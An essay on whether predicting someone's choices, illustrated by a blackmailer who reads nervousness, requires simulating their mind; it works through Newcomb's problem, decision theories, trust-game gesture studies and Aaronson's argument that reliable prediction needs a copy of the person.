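# Predicting behaviour from body language: does a predictor need to simulate a person's mind?

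## A blackmailer who judges by nervousness

People predict one another's choices partly from faces, posture and the pace of a voice. A manager guesses which employee will back down over pay, and a poker player guesses who is about to fold. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what such a prediction requires. Some think outward signs are enough. Others think nobody can predict a choice reliably without building something close to a copy of the chooser, in a brain or a computer, and that the copy may well have experiences of its own. A more radical view is that anything that tracks a choice, by whatever method, in some sense contains the chooser.

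Blackmail is a convenient case for testing these views because a blackmailer has a practical reason to predict how people will behave. A threat brings in money if the victim pays, but if the victim refuses, it wastes effort and may bring the police. So a sensible blackmailer wants to know how the victim would respond to a threat before making it.

Suppose a blackmailer has learned embarrassing secrets about many people. She meets each of them on some pretext, steers the conversation towards the secret without mentioning it, and watches how they react. If their voice trembles and their hands fidget, she blackmails them. Otherwise she leaves them alone.

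The blackmailer is a *predictor*, meaning a person or system, such as a computer, that forecasts someone's choice and acts on the forecast before they choose. She uses *cue-based prediction*, which relies on features that correlate with the choice, such as nervousness, without reproducing the reasoning behind it. She could instead have tried *simulation*, which reproduces, step by step and at some level of detail, how the person reaches the choice.

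### What one cue is worth

These numbers are invented. The blackmailer has 100 possible targets, 50 of whom would pay. When she steers the conversation towards the secret, 40 of the payers and 15 of the refusers look nervous. Each payment brings her $1,000 and each refusal costs her $1,000.

| | Would pay | Would refuse | Share who pay | Result of threatening them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous (55 people) | 40 | 15 | 73% | +$25,000 |
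| Calm (45 people) | 10 | 35 | 22% | −$25,000 |
| Everyone (100 people) | 50 | 50 | 50% | $0 |

If the blackmailer threatens everyone, she breaks even, because the refusals cost her as much as the payments bring in. Threatening only the nervous people brings in $40,000 and costs $15,000, for a profit of $25,000. She has used only one fact about each person, their nervousness, and may have no idea what any of them was thinking.

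The cue works because 80% of payers look nervous and only 30% of refusers do. Payers and refusers are equally numerous, so the odds that a nervous target will pay are 8 to 3, a probability of 73%. For a calm target the odds are 2 to 7, a probability of 22%. The cue's value also depends on how many people would pay. If only 10 people in 100 would pay, and nerves showed at the same rates, 8 payers and 27 refusers would look nervous. A nervous target would then pay with a probability of only 23%, and she would lose $19,000 by threatening the nervous targets.

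How sure she has to be depends on the stakes. If a payment brings in G and a refusal costs C, a threat is worth making when the probability p of payment satisfies pG > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(G + C). With both amounts at $1,000, the threshold is 50%, and the cue is useful because nervous people are above it and calm people are below it. If G stayed at $1,000 but a refusal cost her less than about $286, she should threaten calm people too, and would not need to look at hands. If a refusal cost her more than about $2,667, even 73% would be too low, and she should threaten nobody unless she found a better way of predicting.

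The rule correctly predicts what 75 out of 100 people will do: the 40 nervous payers and the 35 calm refusers. A perfect predictor would threaten only the 50 payers and collect $50,000. A blackmailer using the nervousness rule earns half of that. This is a good result for a glance at someone's hands, but it depends on the example's numbers, which make nervousness a fairly good sign that someone will pay. Only experiments can show how good a sign it is in real people.

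In published blackmail cases, the blackmailer also targets those predicted to pay, but the predictions are much more accurate. In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), an extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for its recovery. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted a hack and attracted bad publicity and the attention of law enforcement, so the extortionist attacks only after predicting that the company will pay. This predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog imagines a highly reliable predictor who blackmails only those who would give in for $100. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* has a near-perfect predictor called Omega, the customary name in this literature, who knows something embarrassing and wants $100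 to keep it quiet. In all three cases the predictor's accuracy is simply stipulated, whereas the nervousness case also includes an ordinary method of prediction, though one that makes a good many mistakes.

### Three questions about the same forecast

An accurate forecast about a victim doesn't show that the blackmailer simulated his mind. Whether the forecast is accurate and whether she reached it by simulation are separate questions, and whether any simulation was conscious is a third.

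Accurate prediction does not show which method the predictor used. A commenter in the discussion of *Prediction and capacity to represent* has no idea how cars work, yet is surprised by almost nothing their own car does. The driver has learned which input goes with which output, and for most trips that is enough. The commenter partly concedes a weakness in the example, which is that engineers design cars so that laypeople can use them. Nobody designed people to be easy for a blackmailer to predict. Still, the example shows that a person can predict a complicated thing well without representing its internal workings.

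*Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* quotes the philosopher Jane Heal's description of a related idea from psychology and philosophy of mind, the "theory theory". According to this theory, someone predicts another person's decision by combining what she knows about that person with a body of information about psychological states, their causes and their effects. That information might be an orderly set of generalisations or, in Heal's words, "a melange of low level rules of thumb". The blackmailer's rule can be even cruder. Unlike a rule of thumb about fear, "restless hands, will pay" links a movement directly to an act and mentions no mental state.

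Simulation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Imagine a second blackmailer who ignores the hands and puts herself in each victim's place. She would give almost anything to keep her own name out of the newspapers, so she always predicts that the victim will pay. She threatens all 100 people, is right about 50 of them and makes no money. She does worse than the blackmailer who watches hands and simulates nothing, because the decision she simulates is largely her own.

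A blackmailer can also combine the two methods. She may see the trembling, take it as a sign of fear, and then imagine how a frightened person in that position would decide, using the visible sign as an input to a simulation. An observer couldn't tell her from a blackmailer who uses only the bare rule, because both watch the hands and make the threat. This makes the original case less clear, since someone who predicts from body language may still be simulating. Whether ordinary people imagine their way into other minds when they predict is a question for psychology, and the story and the arithmetic can't settle it.

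A *conscious model* is a model of a person that has experiences of its own. The definition of simulation covers many things, some of which are more plausibly conscious than others. A blackmailer could write out a chart with three steps: estimate how much the victim fears exposure, compare that with what the victim can afford, and subtract something for stubbornness. The chart reproduces, very coarsely, how someone might reach the decision, but hardly anybody would think that it feels afraid. A computer that tracked every neuron in the victim's brain through the same decision would be a far more serious candidate for consciousness. A few seconds of human imagination fall somewhere in between, and are especially hard to place because they occur in a brain that is already conscious. The blackmailer has experiences while she pictures her victim, but it doesn't follow that the pictured victim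 has any.

A person can accept that the blackmailer's forecasts are good without accepting that she simulates her target's mind. They can also accept that she simulates it but deny that the simulation feels anything. Concluding from her successful forecasts that her model of the target is conscious therefore requires separate support for both claims.

### What depends on the answer

Whether the blackmailer simulates her targets matters partly because a conscious model could suffer. To learn by simulation how a man responds to a threat, she has to threaten the model. If the model is conscious and even roughly faithful, it feels the fright he would have felt. She also has to model every candidate, including those who turn out to be refusers. With a flawless simulation of each of the 100 targets, she threatens 50 real people after threatening 100 models. The refusers never hear from her, but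 their models have been frightened. If she goes by trembling hands alone, the only victims are the people she threatens. To count the harm a predictor does, we therefore need to know how it works, and a record of its successes doesn't show that.

The other reason concerns what the victim should do. If the blackmailer's method involves a conscious model that can't tell itself apart from the original, a person who hears the threat can't be certain of being the original. That person has a further reason to refuse, because if they are the model, their refusal leads the blackmailer to leave the original alone.

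It is a *further* reason because people already disagree about refusing when no conscious model is involved. Bentham's Bulldog grants that it is better to be the sort of person who doesn't give in, since a good predictor leaves such people alone, but thinks it rational to give in once the threat has arrived, because the victim is then "simply paying $100 to avoid having your life ruined". This fits causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects, since paying now can still prevent the exposure but can't change the earlier forecast. Functional decision theorists reject this split between the best disposition and the rational act. Their rule is to choose as if settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is computed, including inside a predictor. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a critique of the theory, notes that under it a blackmail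 victim should let the secret come out. Its supporters, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agents who have it fare, and agents who refuse attract fewer threats.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of this debate has been about Newcomb's problem. In the version in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a person may take box A alone or both A and B. Box B holds $1,000. An hour earlier, a very accurate predictor guessed what the person would do, and put $2,000 in box A if it predicted "A alone" and nothing if it predicted "both". Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and box B adds $1,000 whatever is in box A. Others take only box A, because people who do so generally leave with $2,000 and people who take both generally leave with $1,000. The predictor needn't be superhuman for the conflict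 to arise. If it is right with probability p, one-boxers leave with 2,000p dollars on average and two-boxers with 1,000 + 2,000(1 − p), so one-boxers do better on average when p is above 75%, which is also the hit rate of the nervousness rule. In the more familiar version, the larger prize is $1,000,000 and the threshold is 50.05%.

Blackmail closely resembles Newcomb's problem because in both cases a predictor acts on a forecast and the person chooses afterwards. One important difference is that someone who faces two closed boxes doesn't know what the predictor forecast, whereas someone who receives a blackmail threat knows that the blackmailer expected payment. The variant with transparent boxes, in which the chooser can see the money, is a closer match, and Schwarz discusses it alongside his blackmail case. Unlike the predictor in the plain version of Newcomb's problem, the blackmailer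 also has to forecast a response to a threat that she may never make. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* calls a predictor of this sort "counterfactual", because it works out what someone would do in a situation that may never become real.

Bentham's Bulldog explains that in Newcomb's problem, a functional decision theorist answers differently depending on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs the person's own algorithm, or one very like it, the theorist takes one box, because the algorithm gives the same output in both. If the predictor checks something that correlates with the choice, such as whether the person once had a professor who took both boxes, the theorist takes both, because the choice can't change who taught the class. The theorist also takes both if the predictor looks for a gene that matches the choice 99.9% of the time. Such a gene test would be far more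 accurate than most people's attempts to imagine one another's thoughts, even though it wouldn't reproduce any thinking.

Trembling hands are harder to classify than a gene. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* arranges predictors on a scale from one who goes by nationality alone, through a shrewd human with a good gut sense for people, to one who runs a full simulation. The blackmailer belongs in the middle with the shrewd human. According to the paper, what such an observer senses has a real but limited connection to how the person decides. That seems right for nervousness. A person can't choose a gene, but someone who has firmly resolved never to pay might well have steadier hands partly because of that resolution, though beta blockers could also steady them.

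### Functionalism

Whether any of these predictors contains a mind depends on what a mind is. Much of the debate assumes *functionalism*, the view that a system has a mind because of what its states do, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that makes a person wince, complain and avoid the cause. If a computer had states with the same causes and effects, connected to one another in the same way, a functionalist would say that the computer was in pain.

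The threat causes the victim's fear, which makes his voice shake, affects his guesses about what the neighbours will say, and weighs against his wish to keep the $1,000. Nothing in the rule "restless hands, will pay" has these causes and effects. A sufficiently detailed simulation would have a state with all of them, so a functionalist has good reason to think that the simulation is afraid. Someone who rejects functionalism can resist that conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog does so by stipulating that the simulated algorithm isn't conscious and the person is, in reply to the suggestion that the person facing the boxes might be the simulation. A functionalist can accept this stipulation about a crude simulation but not about a faithful one, whose states would do everything the person's states do.

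Functionalists still have to settle how finely the states must match. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* uses, for a different purpose, a comparison that illustrates the question. Bubble sort and quicksort are procedures for putting a list in order, and they always return the same list but by quite different steps. Someone who wants only to predict the result can use either one in place of the other. A functionalist who considers the steps as well as the result will call them different processes, and will say the same of a victim and a predictor who reach the same answer by different steps. A functionalist who considers only the result can't distinguish the victim from the predictor on that basis.

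## The view that visible signs are enough, and how well they predict

On the simplest view of prediction, the blackmailer who makes predictions from a victim's trembling hands is doing the same sort of thing as a car insurer. Insurers charge nineteen-year-olds more than fifty-year-olds because young drivers have more accidents, and they don't have to imagine being nineteen to do this.

On this view, a predictor can learn the correlation between a visible cue and a choice by counting past cases. The cue needn't cause the choice, and she needn't know why the two go together. Anyone who thinks that prediction requires a model of the person's mind has to say what counting past cases can't provide. The natural answer is that counting may beat chance, but never by much. How accurate it can be is partly a question of arithmetic and partly one for experiments.

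### A predictor who only sorts people into groups

Philosophers usually don't explain how the predictor in Newcomb's problem works, and some doubt that anyone could ever face the problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that a rich and unscrupulous person could set it up today, as long as the predictions don't have to be near-perfect. In his version, an opaque box may hold $1,000,000 and a transparent one holds $1,000. The predictor examines each participant for a short while and then fills the boxes. The participant then goes to another room to choose, with pen and paper and plenty of time.

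The predictor sorts people into categories. One of Neal's examples is the category of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no facts like these give 16 categories. Taking a philosophy course might well influence the choice. Height probably doesn't, but it can still help the forecast because shorter people are more often women, and women may choose differently from men.

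For each category, the predictor needs to know what share of the population belongs to it and what fraction of its members take one box. Sampling easily gives the share, but the fraction is harder to find because people may not do what they say they would in a hypothetical case once they believe that a million dollars is at stake. Neal proposes that the predictor use fraud. It tells a large sample of people that the choice is real, bribes others to testify that its past forecasts were accurate, and records what the sample does. If the results don't support the accuracy it advertised, it starts again with a new sample and a more modest claim. This process might never settle on an accurate claim, because people who hear that the predictor is 70% accurate could behave in a way that allows only 65%, and so on down to chance. Neal thinks this unlikely, since he sees no reason why people should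 become harder to predict when they hear that the predictor is less accurate.

To see how such data become a forecast, suppose that 800 people out of 1,000 belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 200 belong to a group in which 55% do. There are then 150 one-boxers, 40 in the large group and 110 in the small one, and 850 two-boxers. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each group, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants a predictor that is equally accurate about both kinds of people. If it instead forecasts "one box" for everyone in the small group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the large group, it is right about 77% of each kind.

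The 77% accuracy is lower than the 85% a predictor would get by guessing "two boxes" for everybody in this group. But that predictor would be wrong about every one-boxer, and its forecasts would give no information about anyone. Requiring equal accuracy for both kinds of people rules out this strategy.

More facts about each person allow finer categories but require more observations. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million categories, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to get a good estimate for each by counting. Neal suggests a standard statistical shortcut, assuming that the facts and the choice interact only in pairs. This leaves 231 quantities to estimate instead of about two million. The assumption won't be exactly true, but the predictor can use the model's estimates to form a handful of broader groups and check those on new people.

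### Why 50.05% is enough

The accuracy that a Newcomb predictor needs is surprisingly low. The calculation that gave 75% for prizes of $2,000 and $1,000 works here too. If the forecast is right with probability R, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, one-boxing has the higher expectation when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005.

This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what a person should expect on learning that they have done it. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, one-boxers can expect $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy, so the two theories conflict when accuracy is above 50.05%. Neal, who sides with the causal theory in these cases, therefore needs a predictor only slightly better than chance to produce the conflict.

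The threshold is low because the sure $1,000 is tiny compared with the million. If the large prize is M and the small one K, the threshold is ½ + K/2M. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would be 55%. The 50.05% figure therefore depends on the prizes and should not be applied to other predictors. A blackmailer whose forecasts were right 50.05% of the time would make an average of one dollar per threat if half his targets would pay and he stood to gain or lose $1,000 on each threat.

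The evidential calculation also assumes that participants can't work out the forecast for themselves. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that her classmates overwhelmingly favour taking both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and her choice then gives her no more information about it. Milder versions are harder to avoid, since everybody knows things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. In one of Neal's worked cases, the predictor is 70% accurate overall and uses two groups, containing 80% and 20% of the population. A participant in the smaller group who has no idea how either group tends to choose should give the forecast about them a 63% chance of being right, which is still far above 50.05%. When Neal gives the participant more lopsided expectations about the two groups,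 the figure falls as low as 29% for a member of the smaller group who takes both boxes.

Neal calls it "pretty much certain" that ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements would make such a predictor well over 50.05% accurate with real people. He argues that groups of people differ in nearly everything, from their liking for popcorn to their skill at backgammon, so it would be a coincidence if they all chose alike here. This is a good reason to expect some accuracy, but it doesn't show how much, and the 77% above comes from proportions that he assumed.

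The nearest thing to a measurement comes from an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal re-examines. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers in earlier games. There was no such program, and 65% took one box. They later found a simple rule based on those earlier answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. The stakes were only about a dollar, so the participants had little reason to think hard.

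The general claim behind the view is therefore well supported. A predictor can beat chance by counting, without modelling anyone's thoughts, and for some purposes beating chance slightly is enough. But Neal's predictor has a file on each participant, whereas the blackmailer in the original case has only what she can see and hear across a table.

### Gestures before a game of trust

Psychologists have tested whether strangers reveal what they are about to do, often with games in which players can earn more by being selfish. In the Give-Some Game, two players have four tokens each. Each token is worth $1 to a player who keeps it, or $2 to the partner if the player gives it away. If both give everything, each ends up with $8. A player who keeps everything while the partner gives everything gets $12 and leaves the partner with nothing.

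In *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust*, Lee, Knox and colleagues (2013) summarise two earlier experiments in which some of them used this game. In the first, 86 students in Boston who didn't know one another formed pairs and talked for five minutes, some face to face and some by online chat. They heard about the game only after talking. Each then decided how many tokens to give and guessed how many would come back. The students who had met in person guessed about 37% more accurately than those who had chatted online, though the difference only just met the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .05).

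The researchers then counted twelve kinds of movement, including smiles, nods and glances away, in the videos of 42 students who had talked in person. No single movement predicted how much a student would give, but the combined count of four did: touching one's hands, touching one's face, crossing one's arms and leaning back. The effect was modest. The average student made about 11 of these four movements in five minutes, and the researchers' estimate implies that a student who made twice as many would give about 0.4 tokens less.

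A pattern like this can easily turn up by accident. There are 495 ways to pick four movements out of twelve, and the researchers chose their four partly by checking which ones went with stinginess in the same videos. They accepted that this stage was exploratory and ran a second experiment with a humanoid robot called Nexi, which operators controlled from another room. A robot makes only the movements its operators choose, whereas an actor told to cross her arms may also frown without noticing. Sixty-four people talked to Nexi for ten minutes. It made the four suspicious movements for 31 of them and ordinary conversational gestures for the other 33. The people who saw the suspicious movements trusted the robot less, although they liked it just as much, and people who trusted it less gave it fewer tokens.

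The robot experiment is good evidence that these movements change what observers expect, but it doesn't show whether those expectations are accurate. Nexi was in effect a puppet, so it had no selfish plan for its arms to reveal. A blackmailer needs to know whether real people who make the movements go on to behave differently, and the evidence on that still came from the 42 students.

### A program that counts gestures

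Lee and colleagues then built a predictor using recordings of 112 students in 56 pairs, who had talked for five minutes and then played the same game. They trained a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundaries between classes. Its input was 30 numbers per student, covering how often and for how long the student made the four movements, the same measures for the student's partner, and the differences between the two. Its predictions of how many tokens each student would give were off by 0.74 on average. The students' partners, who could also draw on the conversation and their knowledge of people, were off by 1.00 on average.

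The researchers suspected that the order of the movements mattered too. They used hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as the output of a system that moves between unobserved states, each of which makes some outputs more likely than others. They trained one model on the gestures of 46 students who had given two tokens and another on those of 26 students who had given all four. They then calculated which model was more likely to have produced the gestures of a student left out of the training. This method picked the right group for 51 of the 72 students, or 71%. Always picking the larger group would have been right for 64%. In the sequence generated by the model for students who had given two tokens, movements associated with distrust tended to come in runs. When the researchers gave counts of such patterns to the original program, its average error fell to 0.71.

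The program's "hidden states" are places in a diagram, three for the less generous group and five for the generous one, and they only make certain gestures more or less probable. They don't represent what the students were thinking, and the program does not compare a dollar for oneself with two for somebody else. This is a very pure case of cue-based prediction, and the program did better than the people in the room.

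Removing the data on the partner's movements hurt the program's forecasts more than removing the data on the student whose choice it was predicting. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that people's own movements reveal their intentions. Lee and colleagues suggest that people decide how far to trust partly by reacting to the other person's behaviour. If so, a blackmailer might learn more about what her victim will do from her own movements than from the victim's.

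The program's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the four movements partly because they worked in the earlier experiment, which supplied 20 of the 56 pairs later used to test the program. They also tried several ways of improving the program and kept the one that lowered the error on the same data. Its guesses also varied too little to pick out unusual people. The version with an average error of 0.74 guessed two tokens for 90 students and three for the other 22, so it missed all thirteen who gave one token or none.

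### The same gestures in Los Angeles

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, tested the four movements on new people. They put 105 students into same-sex groups of three strangers and let each group talk for ten minutes. The students then learned that they would play a game with each of the other two. A player could defect by keeping $3 or cooperate by transferring it to the other player, who would receive $6. The students cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions, or 66%.

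The researchers asked four kinds of judge to guess these decisions, and paid for each correct guess. Students guessed how each of the others had treated them, and also how the other two had treated each other. Separate groups watched the conversations on video, some knowing in advance that they would have to guess and some not. None of the four groups did significantly better than chance overall:

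- Students guessing how another had treated them were right 109 times out of 206, against 108 expected by chance.
- Students guessing how the other two had treated each other were right 112 times out of 206, against 117 expected.
- Viewers who knew about the task in advance were right 213 times out of 411, against 207 expected.
- Viewers who didn't know were right 228 times out of 409, against 210 expected (p = .06).

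The last group came closest, but its success was limited to viewers judging people of the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues hadn't predicted this and noticed it only when they looked through the data, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The four Boston movements predicted behaviour no better than the judges did. Manson and colleagues got detailed coding instructions from the Boston team, and their two coders agreed closely with each other. Yet students who touched their faces, crossed their arms and leaned back more often were no more likely to defect. Each additional unit on the gesture scale multiplied the odds of cooperating by 0.97, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The movements didn't predict the judges' guesses either, although people had reacted to them when a robot made them.

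Two differences between the experiments might explain this. One used pairs and the other groups of three, and one let players give anything from zero to four tokens while the other made them keep or transfer them all. But the Los Angeles researchers ran the better test, because they had usable gesture data on about twice as many people and tested a combination that somebody else had already specified. If the four movements predict selfishness at all, they don't do so reliably enough to work in a different city with a slightly different game.

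Other facts about the students did predict their choices. In a separate analysis of the same game, the researchers found that students from wealthier neighbourhoods cooperated more, and that students in general cooperated more with people whom others rated as attractive. Knowing the students' childhood addresses would therefore have helped a predictor more than watching their arms. This favours the sort of predictor that Neal describes over the sort that reads body language.

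In 177 of 204 cases, a student guessed that the other person would make the same choice, to cooperate or defect, that the student had just made. Because the students guessed after deciding, some may have been justifying their own choices. Most of these guesses could have come from the student's own choice, without any information from the other person's face.

People have done better in experiments where everyone knew about the game while they talked. Manson and colleagues describe one in which groups of three talked for half an hour, could make promises that nobody would enforce, and then predicted each other's choices better than chance. Another team got the same result even after leaving out predictions about people who had openly said they would defect. In a third experiment, people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their promise than people who showed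 contempt.

Manson and colleagues point out that promises change the task into one of detecting liars. A blackmailer may eventually face that task, for example if her victim responds to the threat by saying "publish it, I don't care" and she wants to know whether he means it. But at the earlier meeting, when she is choosing whom to threaten, he hasn't said anything about paying, so there is no lie to detect.

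### Guessing the same for everyone

All these judges can be compared with making the same guess every time, without looking at anyone. In the Boston game the best constant guess was two tokens, which is what 41% of students gave. It would have been off by 0.83 tokens on average. The human partners did worse, at 1.00, and Lee and colleagues' program did somewhat better. In Los Angeles, guessing "cooperate" every time would have been right 66% of the time, while the best of the four groups of judges was right 56% of the time.

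This comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the constant guesser knows how people generally behave in the game and the students didn't. In Boston they expected to receive 2.28 tokens on average and received 2.58, so part of their error was pessimism. A practised blackmailer would know her base rate, as an insurer does, but she would get it from keeping records. Looking at the person is supposed to improve on that base rate, and in these two experiments people who looked predicted less accurately than they would have from the records alone.

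### Can anyone see that a person is nervous?

Nervousness is closer to the blackmail case than trust games are, because nervousness is what the blackmailer thinks she sees. In 2023, researchers in the Netherlands published an experiment on whether nervousness shows in the face. They used a webcam to film 154 students answering three standard job-interview questions, for about two minutes in all. The students were practising for a job application and were told to perform as well as they could. The students later rated how nervous they had felt, from 1 to 10. Six professional recruiters each watched 104 of the videos without sound and rated the students' nervousness on the same scale.

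The recruiters' ratings were almost unrelated to how nervous the students said they had been, with a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The recruiters also hardly agreed with each other. They seem to have been looking for the wrong signs. High ratings went with lowered inner eyebrows and a persistently angry or sad look, but students who reported being very nervous tended to have wide eyes, closed lips and repeated small lifts of the eyebrows. Those changes are brief and easily missed, and recruiters have little chance to learn to spot them because they rarely find out whether a candidate was really nervous.

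A computer program did much better. It combined measurements of 17 facial movements over time into a score that correlated at 0.47 with the students' own ratings. At first sight, this supports the view that visible signs are enough, because the program detected signs that people missed and did so without modelling a mind.

The 0.47 should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers started with more than 300 measurements for 154 people, kept those that correlated best with the self-ratings, and reported the final result on the same people they had used to build the program. They acknowledged that this could have inflated the result. On average, the program's score was 1.6 points from the student's own rating. The ratings had a standard deviation of 2.1, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, guessing the average for every student would have been off by about 1.7 points. The program could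 therefore rank students roughly, but its estimate for any one student was barely more accurate than guessing the average.

The experiment also applies better to some blackmailers than to others. The recruiters saw mainly faces and had no sound, so they couldn't hear a wavering voice. The blackmailer listens as well as looks, and she can steer the conversation towards the secret and watch for a change, which may tell her more than a general impression of a stranger. Six recruiters are too few to show that nobody can ever see nervousness. But their experience in judging candidates didn't help them, and a blackmailer's confidence isn't evidence that she can see it.

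### From nervousness to payment

These experiments measured how nervous people felt, or how much they gave to a stranger in a game. None recorded whether people gave in to a threat. A blackmailer who relies on nervousness needs it to predict whether someone will pay, and nothing in the evidence so far shows that it does.

It isn't obvious that nervous people are more likely to pay. Someone terrified of exposure may pay at once, or may panic and tell a spouse or a lawyer, which makes the threat much weaker. A calm person may pay because $1,000 means little to him. People are also nervous for reasons unrelated to the secret. In the Dutch experiment they were nervous because somebody would be judging them, and meeting a stranger who asks odd questions could also make someone nervous.

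Each uncertain link weakens the forecast. If a visible sign predicts payment only through the victim's nervousness, its correlation with payment is its correlation with nervousness multiplied by the correlation between nervousness and payment. Suppose the blackmailer reads faces as well as the Dutch program, at 0.47, and suppose generously that nervousness correlates with payment at 0.5. The sign then correlates with payment at about 0.24. In the invented case where 80% of payers and 30% of refusers looked nervous, the correlation was 0.50. Even if nervousness predicted payment perfectly, a blackmailer with the program's skill would reach only 0.47. The comparison is rough, since one figure concerns a ten-point scale and the other a yes-or-no choice, but it suggests that the cue in the invented case was unusually informative.

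A defender of the view can correctly reply that the rule "restless hands, will pay" doesn't mention nervousness, so it could work for some other reason, perhaps because people who fidget also dislike conflict. This is why the recruiters' failure doesn't refute the view. But to know whether the rule works, a blackmailer would need records of how people with restless hands responded to threats, and an ordinary blackmailer has very few. She probably started by assuming that frightened people pay and never checked.

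An experimenter could test the link without seriously harming anyone. Two players meet and talk on camera. One of them then gets the power to demand half of the other's earnings, and to destroy all of those earnings if the other refuses. Judges or a program would try to predict from the recording who gives in, and the experimenter would compare their accuracy with that of always guessing the same outcome. This would at least measure submission, which trust games don't, although losing $20 in a laboratory is much less serious than losing a marriage.

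### Rare payers, faked calm and new settings

The nervousness rule lost money once payers were rare, and a much more accurate predictor can lose money in the same way. One of Neal's examples, adapted to blackmail, shows how. Suppose that 40 people in a group of 100 would pay, and nobody in a second group of 900 would. A predictor picks 94% of the small group at random, forecasts that they will pay, and forecasts that everyone else will refuse. These forecasts are right for about 94% of payers and 94% of refusers. But of the 94 people the blackmailer threatens, only about 38 pay. If each payment brings in $1,000 and each refusal loses $1,000, the blackmailer loses nearly $19,000 overall.

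Victims can also change the cue. A person who would pay has good reason to look calm, because the blackmailer doesn't threaten people who look calm. Some theorists of cooperation think that emotional signals stay honest because they are hard to fake. Manson and colleagues raise the standard objection that if looking honest is an advantage, anyone who can easily learn to do it will benefit, and the signal will lose its value. The effect on the blackmailer depends on who learns. If payers and refusers become equally good at hiding their nerves, she finds fewer nervous targets, but nervousness predicts payment as well as before. If only the payers practise, and half of those who used to tremble learn to sit still, the share of payers among her nervous targets falls from 73% to 57%, using the earlier figures.

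The trust experiments can't show how much of this happens, because their participants didn't know that a game was coming and had nothing to hide. The Dutch students had some reason to seem relaxed, and the program still found traces of nervousness. But nobody had told the students which signs it was measuring, and a cue may stop working once people know about it.

A cue that predicts behaviour in one situation can fail in a slightly different one. Lee and colleagues ran another experiment with 32 students, identical to the earlier ones except that they told the students that people gave one token on average. This time, students who made more friendly movements (leaning forward, smiling, and keeping the arms open or in the lap) gave more. But when the researchers added these movements to their program and ran it on the original recordings, its average error rose from 0.74 to 0.83 tokens, no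 better than guessing "two" for everyone. Either the result was a fluke, or friendly movements predicted generosity only where people expected little of it.

Lee and colleagues expect their program to do worse in other settings, such as a job interview, because it was trained only on American undergraduates chatting in a laboratory. A larger system with far more recordings might learn which signs matter in which settings. The blackmailer's case would still be unusually hard, because her targets differ in age, wealth and what they have to lose, and there are very few recordings of such people shortly before they were threatened.

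## The view that reliable prediction needs a copy of the person

The best cue-based rules in those experiments were right about 71% of the time. The predictors in philosophers' stories do far better, and the extortionist errs only once in a trillion trillion times. Some writers think that no number of extra cues would produce that sort of accuracy, and that a predictor that is nearly always right must contain something close to a copy of the person.

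### Counting letters at Camp Kirkville

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a story about Newcomb's problem to argue that reliable prediction needs a copy of the person. Someone standing in front of the two boxes resents the predictor, who reminds them of Andrew, a patronising counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once told them off for hiding candy bars under the bed. To test how well the predictor can follow their thoughts, they count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". The total is 27, an odd number, so they take one box.

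To get this right, the predictor had to know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy bars. It also had to know that these memories would surface at that moment and that the person would count the letters. The person could just as well have used something else, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. The argument has four steps:

1. A person can make the choice depend on any of their memories, feelings or thoughts.
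2. A predictor that is right whatever the choice depends on must be able to work out all of those memories, feelings and thoughts, and so can predict anything else about the person.
3. Anything that can predict a person's behaviour that well is a copy of the person.
4. So a predictor that reliably forecasts the choice contains a copy of the person.

Aaronson calls forecasting the choice "you-complete", after the term in computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve all the others. The third step is a definition. Aaronson proposes that "you" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. Someone who rejects this definition can still accept the first two steps and say that the predictor has an extraordinarily complete model of the person, but not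 a second person. The first two steps need checking first, because if they fail, the predictor may not need a complete model.

### One choice or every choice

A reader of the post objected that the predictor only has to forecast whether the person takes one box or both, so it might need to reproduce only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the person can make the choice depend on any other part. He compared this with the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will ever stop. Someone who could solve it could also find out whether a program ever reaches a particular state. They would write a second program that runs the first and stops only if the first reaches that state, then determine whether the second stops. In much the same way, someone could use a reliable predictor to find out whether Andrew's name has an even number of letters, by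 persuading the person to take one box if it does and both if it doesn't, then looking at the forecast.

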